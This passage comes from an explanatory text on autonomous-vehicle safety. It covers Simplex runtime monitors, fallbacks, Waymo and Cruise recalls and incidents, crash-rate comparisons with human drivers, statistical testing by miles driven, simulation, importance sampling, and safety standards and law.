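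0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.25%,

or about 1 in 400. That is 25 times the rate that independence would give, even though neither sensor has become worse on average.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, offer a rule of thumb for how fog affects lidar. The beam fades in proportion to e^(−σR), where R is the distance and σ measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. If the lidar always needs the same minimum signal, its maximum range is inversely proportional to σ. Typical values of σ are 0.1 in clear air, 1 in haze and 10 in fog, so a range of 75 metres in clear air would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze and 0.75 metres in fog. The rule probably exaggerates the loss because it ignores the way echoes weaken with distance even in clear air. A smaller loss would still matter if the same fog also impaired the camera.

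Combining sensors can also make them depend on one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the usual design, in which one program merges camera, lidar and radar data into a single picture. If the program needs all three, mud on the camera lens can spoil the whole picture. The alternative is two separate systems, each able to drive safely without the other.

Separate systems can make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that simple neural networks that process data from the same sensor often fail together. The finding does not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ much more from one another, but it is a reason to measure whether failures are independent rather than assume they are.

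Some faults also go undetected when sensors are compared. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives frozen or delayed data and bad calibration as examples. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, every sensor can still appear healthy even though their data no longer line up. At 50 metres, that error shifts an object's apparent position sideways by about 90 cm, which may be enough to put a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

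### A simple controller that can overrule the learned one

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the Simplex architecture, a layer that does not require proof that the complex software is correct. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Similarly, the Boeing 777's advanced flight controller is meant to stay within conditions where a simpler, well-understood one can keep the aircraft stable.

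The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough. If the learned controller drives towards a wall until the car can no longer stop in time, even a perfect safe controller can't prevent the crash. Engineers therefore calculate the set of situations from which the safe controller can still recover, and the monitor switches before the car leaves that set.

Bansal and colleagues applied this design to obstacle detection. Their safety program looks at the slope between neighbouring lidar points. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and rises sharply at an obstacle. Because the program follows fixed geometric rules, engineers can work out in advance what it will detect. Roughly, it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

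y ≥ k × x + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, for example, the program detects a half-metre obstacle from up to 40 metres away. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 46 mph, so that becomes its highest safe speed.

To avoid a collision, the program only needs to know which parts of the road are occupied. It never has to identify the obstacle, so the changing labels in Tempe would not have affected it. But the guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away from the car. It does not cover a woman walking across the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes crossing road users as an open problem.

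A cautious safety check can also keep a car from finishing its drive. The 2026 team simulated a learned driving system that failed to see a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed in all ten runs, and adding the safety program prevented every crash. With the obstacle in the next lane, the learned system alone finished every run safely, but with the safety program the car stopped needlessly so often that it finished only 10% of runs. When the team let the safety program use the learned system's lane detection, it usually eased off the accelerator instead of braking to a stop, and the car finished 70%.

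The improvement adds a risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f1 be the chance that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe action, f2 the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f3 the chance that a lane error misleads the safety program. If both detections fail, the chance of an unsafe action is

without a safety program: f1 + f2 − f1 × f2

with a separate safety program: f1

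with a safety program that uses lane detection: f1 + f2 × f3 − f1 × f2 × f3.

If f1 is 20%, f2 is 90% and f3 is 50%, the results are 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues treat the two detections as independent because neither uses the other's output, and they exclude double failures from the guarantee. But in their test, a single neural network produced both outputs from the same sensors. Snow could hide the lane markings and also make obstacles harder to recognise, so a distribution shift could cause the double failure that the guarantee excludes.

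The safe controller can also have a sim-to-real gap, because a safety proof covers only the conditions it models. A proof for a car on dry asphalt, for example, does not cover the same car on ice. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes a Simplex design meant to keep a vehicle within 1 metre of its path. This worked in simulation, but the team had to add safety margins on a physical vehicle because the calculations had left out some of its behaviour. The team lists wheel slip and motor delays as effects to include in future versions.

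### Stopping, handing over and other fallbacks

When a monitor rejects an action, the machine needs a fallback. Or's examples are a modified action, a safe stop, a backup controller and a call for human help. For driverless cars, regulators use "minimal risk condition" to mean a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that the car should reach after a failure.

Handing control to a person assumes that the person is paying attention, understands the situation and has time to act. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warn that human supervisors are often ineffective. Frequent alarms tire them, they lose track of what the machine is doing, and their skills fade without practice. The NTSB adds that people are worse at noticing failures when they are rare, so improving the software can weaken this fallback.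 In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman. Uber later went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away from the road for several seconds.

A distribution shift can cause a handover to fail even if the operator is alert, because software that doesn't detect a problem won't prompt the operator to take over. The operator then has to spot the error unaided, in a car that appears to be driving normally.

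Stopping needs no human help, but it relies on the place being safe and on the machine having detected what is around it. In West Hollywood, a Serve delivery robot made a fail-safe stop in the path of a man on a mobility scooter. Pulling over is often safer than stopping in traffic, but it requires more movement and more information about the surroundings. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. To pull over in fog, a car has to find the edge of the road with sensors that the fog has weakened. A gradual stop in its own lane requires less information, but drivers behind may not see the car in time.

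## What do driverless-car failures on public roads show?

The Cruise crash shows how a fallback manoeuvre can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull off the road. A side camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software didn't keep track of them.

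California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles.

Failures at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have been less severe but more frequent, and official documents describe several in detail. Waymo owns its robotaxis and can update them remotely, so its recalls are usually software updates.

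### A software update and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, near children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents were likely to have occurred.

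Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had an older feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

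The fault came from the combination of the two parts. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. Engineers would need to run the complete new release on recorded or simulated school-bus stops to catch such a fault, because testing the predictions alone would not show how the rest of the software uses them.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that the company's cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over not blocking it. On 10 December it filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles. By then it had linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

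The school district in Austin, Texas, had a higher count, with 19 documented illegal passes. Topka (2025) cited that figure in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA on 24 November, and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Both figures can be right, because Waymo counted only citations it had traced to this fault, while the district counted every violation it had documented.

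### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The incidents continued after the update. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of the new cases had a different cause from the one identified in the recall.

On the morning of 12 January an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

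1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote worker, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed.

There was no crash. The car followed safety researchers' advice to stop and ask a person when unsure, but the person gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account gives no reason for the answer. The worker may have had a poor view, misunderstood the question or been careless, and each of these would need a different remedy.

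The design of the fallback matters too, because one wrong word was enough to send the car past the bus. Suppose that the car's software gives a 70% chance that the signals are active, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11%.

Waiting another half a minute usually does little harm, so an 11% chance of driving past children is too high. The car could stay where it is until the stop arm folds away or a second worker agrees with the first. A second opinion would help less if both workers had to rely on the same unclear picture. When the car is wrong about the bus, waiting blocks traffic for no reason, which is presumably why the company lets people overrule the car.

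### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

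Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports the same claim. The claim is encouraging but does not show that the illegal passes have stopped, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation and schools were closed for much of the summer.

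NHTSA's statement does not show that the update failed either. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and about 35 school weeks then passed before the query. If the cars illegally passed two buses a week before the update and one a week after it, the totals would be 18 and 35, so about two-thirds of the incidents would have followed an update that halved the weekly rate. A growing fleet would increase the later total further. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after. Bot Mutiny notes that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so the public cannot calculate this rate.

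The update could also have worked as intended without preventing the January incident. It changed how the car weighs a stopped bus against the risk of blocking one, but the car in that incident drove on because a person told it that the signals were off.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025, after testing cars on them for years. In April 2026 six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learns about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

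Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car might therefore detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard. The recall covered software produced since March 2022, so this weakness was probably much older than the school-bus fault, which came from a single release.

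The update made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The filing lists 3,871 vehicles, a number that NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms.

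The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

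Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrections, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then paused all freeway driving, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

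On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The second recall came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

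| Recall filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 (25E084) | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update finished 17 November 2025 |
| 12 June 2026 (26E035) | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update finished 29 June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 (26E086) | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet; cars stay off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Update finished 6 November 2026 |

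The two November figures come from Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 instead. That is the June figure, probably given by mistake, since the November recalls also cover the newer sixth generation of Waymo's system. The rows cannot be added because many cars appear in several recalls.

The number of cars involved can also be misleading. The seven in the Bay Area on 18 May share their software, so they may all have exposed the same weakness. But a car that enters a closed lane can warn the next one only if the company has a system for passing on the warning. If the other cars had been warned within minutes of the first mistake, some of them could have avoided repeating it.

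### Which source explains each failure?

The table gives the most likely source of each failure.

| Case | Most likely source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Blind spot for a person under the car | The choice to pull over was a separate design decision |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Mismatch between the car's priorities and traffic law | Engineers may have written the priorities by hand |
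| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Human error in the fallback | Why the car was unsure, and what the worker could see |
| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Blind spot and wrong priorities | How many cars failed for each reason |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Probably the same as in spring | Waymo is still working on a remedy |
| Officer directing traffic | Possibly a failure to remember the officer | Waymo has released few details |

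Distribution shift is missing from the middle column, but it may have contributed to several cases. In the school-bus case, Waymo's own update changed the predictions that reached the older feature, which was a distribution shift for that feature even though the streets stayed the same. On freeways, opening the service to the public probably made the cars encounter closed lanes more often, which would have exposed an old weakness without making the software worse. A closure also changes the right action at a familiar place. This resembles concept shift if the car relies heavily on a stored map that shows the lane as open. If the car relies on its cameras, the shift is in the inputs, because the cones make the scene look different.

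The Waymo case with the officer resembles the Tempe crash, where Uber's software kept discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions. If Waymo's software dropped the officer's instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, both failures happened because the software didn't retain earlier information. They would then need a different remedy from the Tesla crashes NHTSA is investigating, where glare or fog made the cameras less useful.

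Some crashes may not involve a software failure. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA will examine whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day and the children nearby, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). A careful human driver might also have hit the child, or might have slowed down well before the SUV.

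### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. In their published method for such comparisons, the company's researchers divide crashes by miles driven without anyone at the wheel, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same cities.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used this method in a 2024 paper in Traffic Injury Prevention. The paper covered 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The table gives crashes per million miles.

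| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% lower |
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% lower |

The injury rate was based on only about four Waymo crashes. A 2025 paper by the same group covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. The growing mileage makes it much less likely that Waymo was just lucky, but deaths are so rare that comparing them would take far more driving.

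The human figures are harder to establish than Waymo's because companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, even many small ones, while human drivers often don't call the police after a minor crash. The researchers therefore raised the human rate to allow for unreported crashes. This correction could be too large, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the true human injury rate were a third lower than their estimate, Waymo's rate would still be about 68% below the true human rate.

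The comparison also depends on where and how people drive. The 2025 paper adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, much like importance weighting. Other differences can remain, such as the weather, the time of day and the age of the cars. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right baseline for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent today, but beating it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

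Outside evidence supports the same conclusion, but little of it is fully independent. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Swiss Re supplied the human figures from its own records, which avoids the problem of missing police reports, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

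In a 2024 paper in Nature Communications, Abdel-Aty and Ding of the University of Central Florida compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving features to 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but about five times worse at dawn and dusk and about two times worse when turning. The study used crash records rather than miles driven, pooled data from several companies, and included vehicles with a person at the wheel, so it cannot confirm or refute Waymo's crash rate.

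### How both records can be true

Waymo's injury-crash rate can be low even though its cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally, because a pass that injures nobody is not an injury crash. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles at two million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 50 injury crashes at their rate of 2.80 per million miles, and Waymo would have had about 11 at its rate of 0.60. If one of the illegal passes had also injured a child, Waymo's rate would have risen to about 0.66, which is 77% below the human rate instead of 79%.

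The same mistakes look much worse when counted per encounter with a stopped school bus. Suppose Waymo's cars met one every 10,000 miles, or 1,800 times in those nine weeks. The 12 citations would then mean an illegal pass in 0.7% of encounters. The true share would be higher, since not every illegal pass led to a citation.

These 24 passes caused no collisions, but they are too few to show that such passes are safe. If one pass in 100 injured a child, there would still be a 79% chance of no injuries in 24 passes (0.99^24). Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, so the risk may well be much lower.

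Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo's safety board reviewed figures on human violations before it decided on the recall. One morning on one street is too little data to estimate how often human drivers do this, but stop-arm cameras record every vehicle that passes illegally. If school districts also counted the vehicles that stop, they could compare Waymo with human drivers at the same buses.

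Even if Waymo did better than people in that comparison, it would have good reason to correct a known fault, since one update reaches the whole fleet. Schoolchildren and road workers also bear most of the risk from these two faults, while much of the benefit of a low crash rate goes to passengers and other drivers.

The 2025 comparison covered surface streets, so it offers little evidence about closed freeway lanes. California's ban is consistent with both records because it applies only to freeways. Waymo's driverless cars can still carry passengers on city streets, where there is good evidence of fewer injuries. Paoletto reports that the company has to show that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to the state's freeways.

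## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

The most direct evidence that a car is safe is a long record of driving without accidents. A fleet can drive enough within months to show that minor crashes are rare, but showing that deaths are rare takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### The miles calculation

Suppose that a car has fatal accidents at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which for a tiny r is almost exactly e^(−r × n). If that chance is 5%, a car with a rate of r or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than r. Solving e^(−r × n) = 0.05 gives

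n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, compares driverless cars with American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

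That distance is a minimum. If one person dies during the test, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. According to Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes even more driving to show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
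| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The distances in the last row give a fleet that really is 20% better an 80% chance of proving it.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so there is good evidence about Waymo's injury rate but not about its death rate. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. Even if nobody had died in those 200 million miles, that would only show that the death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the human rate.

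### What a change does to old miles

The formula assumes that r stays constant, so the car and the roads must not change. A software update can change r. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and no amount of testing on the previous release could have revealed that. Moving to a new city changes the mix of situations the cars encounter, so r can rise even if the software stays the same.

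The 2026 pricing paper counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles and three software versions. If each version drove a third of those miles, it drove about 39 million. Even with no deaths, that would only show that the version's death rate was below 7.7 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate.

Restarting the testing from zero after every change is too strict, since most of the software and most of the streets stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving old evidence partial credit. An assessor states a few beliefs about the car, and the method finds the lowest confidence in its safety that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would support. In the paper's example, the car has driven in winter, and the assessor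 is 90% sure that it is at least as safe in summer. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about summer.

The method does not yet cover software updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that relying on data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for learned components, because engineers cannot explain well enough how the models work. A co-author of an earlier reply to Kalra and Paddock defends the general approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message from December 2025. The co-author argues that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence before a car drives, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. But the co-author concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and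 depend heavily on that earlier confidence.

### Scenario libraries

Engineers can collect dangerous situations in a library and test a system on each one, instead of waiting for them to occur. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. The researchers tested 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. The gap between the cars and their difference in speed define each cut-in. The researchers took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, left out trivial and unavoidable cases, and ran 36 cases three times each.

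Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills, with a single collision counting as failure. It collided in 79% of runs when a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, but in only 2.6% of 273 runs when it turned left across oncoming traffic. A test with 40 runs would have missed a fault that rare about a third of the time.

A library also has gaps between its cases. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in their cut-in example they rule out hidden failures near a passed case altogether. Their stated 95% confidence depends on that assumption, but one of their findings counts against it. In longer simulated drives, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. Autoware's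 developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to include ordinary scenes in a library, but unusual scenes could still be more dangerous. If they made up 2% of miles driven and 10% of crashes, they would have more than five times as many crashes per mile as ordinary scenes.

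### Does a simulated failure happen in reality?

Most libraries run in simulators. A simulator that is too easy can create false confidence, and one with unrealistic faults can lead engineers to work on problems the real car doesn't have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and real driving. Only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as sensor data and driving behaviour together. A more realistic camera image is easy to demonstrate, but it does not prove that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road.

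Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this with a small robot car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in four ways:

- entirely in simulation
- with the real car moving but receiving simulated sensor data
- with simulated obstacles inserted into the real car's sensor data
- with the real car and real obstacles

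Pure simulation underestimated how much the car's behaviour varied. Moving the real car made the motion more realistic, but differences in sensor data affected the car's behaviour more. Inserting obstacles into real sensor data reproduced the real failures best. The study used two driving systems and a few static obstacles, so it is better evidence of where simulators go wrong than of how large the error would be for a full-size car in traffic.

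The Michigan team instead compared its simulated human drivers with the state's crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The method adjusts the simulated drivers' mistakes to fit real crash statistics, so this agreement is only limited evidence that the simulation is realistic. The team also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of camera and lidar data, so the simulation could not reveal a failure caused by glare or an unfamiliar mobility scooter.

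Simulation can also make a small number of real tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes replaying two seconds of a recorded event and then simulating the next eight. Simulated and real results were highly correlated for measures such as how well the car kept to its lane. If the correlation is ρ, unlimited simulation can cut the variance of a real-world estimate to 1 − ρ² times its original value. With ρ² = 0.9, an estimate can be as precise as one from ten times as many real tests without simulation. Engineers can measure this correlation for lane-keeping because cars do it constantly, but they can hardly measure it for fatal crashes because those are so rare.

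### Searching for rare crashes

A simulated car that drives as well as a person also crashes only about once in 330,000 miles. Importance sampling speeds up the search by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then correcting the result with importance weights. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Then

crash rate = average over simulated drives of [P(x) / q(x)] × (1 if the car crashes, 0 if not).

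Suppose that on one drive in a million, another driver runs a red light in front of the car, and the car crashes half the time. Ordinary simulation needs about two million drives to produce one such crash. If the simulator stages the event on one drive in 100, then 10,000 drives produce about 50 crashes. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a crash, because the simulator stages the event 10,000 times as often as it really happens, and this gives the correct rate of one crash in two million drives.

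With this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Crashes that frequent, about one every 330 miles, would also have shown up in ordinary simulation. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method's ability to find faults than for its ability to measure the crash rate of a very safe car.

The main danger is a type of crash that the search never finds. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate can then be far too low while its apparent error is acceptable. Suppose that a number drawn from a standard bell curve describes how another driver behaves, and that the car crashes if the number is above 4 or below −3. The true crash probability is 0.14%. A search that has found only the crashes above 4 will concentrate on numbers near 4 and estimate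 0.003%, about 44 times too low. Even a million drives simulated this way would almost certainly not include a number below −3.

Arief and colleagues' remedy is to train a classifier to mark out a region containing all the failures, along with some safe situations, and use it to calculate an upper limit on the crash probability. The region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if a dangerous situation stays dangerous when every factor gets worse. That assumption is reasonable for speed and distance, but not for a fault like the one in the roundabout, which needs one exact position.

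### Silent running and staged release

A company can also run its software in a car that a person drives. The software plans actions without carrying them out, and engineers study the moments when its plan differed from what the driver did. This adds no risk and tests the software on real sensor data. But many differences are harmless, and the recording cannot show how traffic would have reacted if the software had braked. As in imitation learning, the test also misses situations that the software's own mistakes would have led to, because the driver keeps the car out of them.

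Self-driving software eventually has to be used on real roads, and a company can release it in stages, starting with a few cars on easy roads and expanding as evidence of its safety grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage to a cautious prediction of how likely the cars are to keep operating without failure.

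The miles formula shows why the stages should grow gradually. After 10 million miles without a serious injury, the rate could still be 3 per 10 million miles. The next 10 million miles could then bring about three serious injuries, while a next stage of 100 million miles could bring about 30. Staging limits the harm from a bad system, but people on the road still bear the risk while the company collects evidence. Updating the system partway through a stage also weakens the case for moving to the next one.

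### How standards treat unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. If a delivery robot overlooks clear glass, bus shelters are an unknown unsafe scenario until its makers notice the problem. The shelters are then a known unsafe scenario, and the makers can add a sensor or avoid streets that have them. Engineers have to reduce both unsafe groups, by fixing the failures they know about and searching for others, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, but Good–Turing estimation can suggest how often unseen kinds of scene will turn up.

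UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that connects each safety claim to evidence and states the assumptions behind it. For example, a company might claim that its robot gives way to wheelchair users, support this with track tests, and assume that its sensors are clean. UL 4600 has no fixed test that a product must pass. Its long lists of topics make it harder to overlook a hazard, but a company can still write a convincing argument from weak evidence. Independent assessors therefore need to challenge the argument. Hodge and colleagues add that a safety case holds only within the operational design domain and needs maintenance throughout the system's life, because changing conditions can make an assumption false.

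ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. It extends safety engineering to the choice of training data, the testing of learned models and monitoring after release.

Liu and colleagues object that all three documents focus on the vehicle's own functions and neglect its effect on traffic, such as a sudden stop that causes a rear-end collision. They promote their own tests as the answer, but the approaches are compatible, since a crash rate from their simulator could serve as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case.

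### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, but it sets no numerical threshold. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings, for example through backup systems. Where relevant, developers must also guard against adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

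These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act leaves cars to vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles mention one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death to show that it meets the target.

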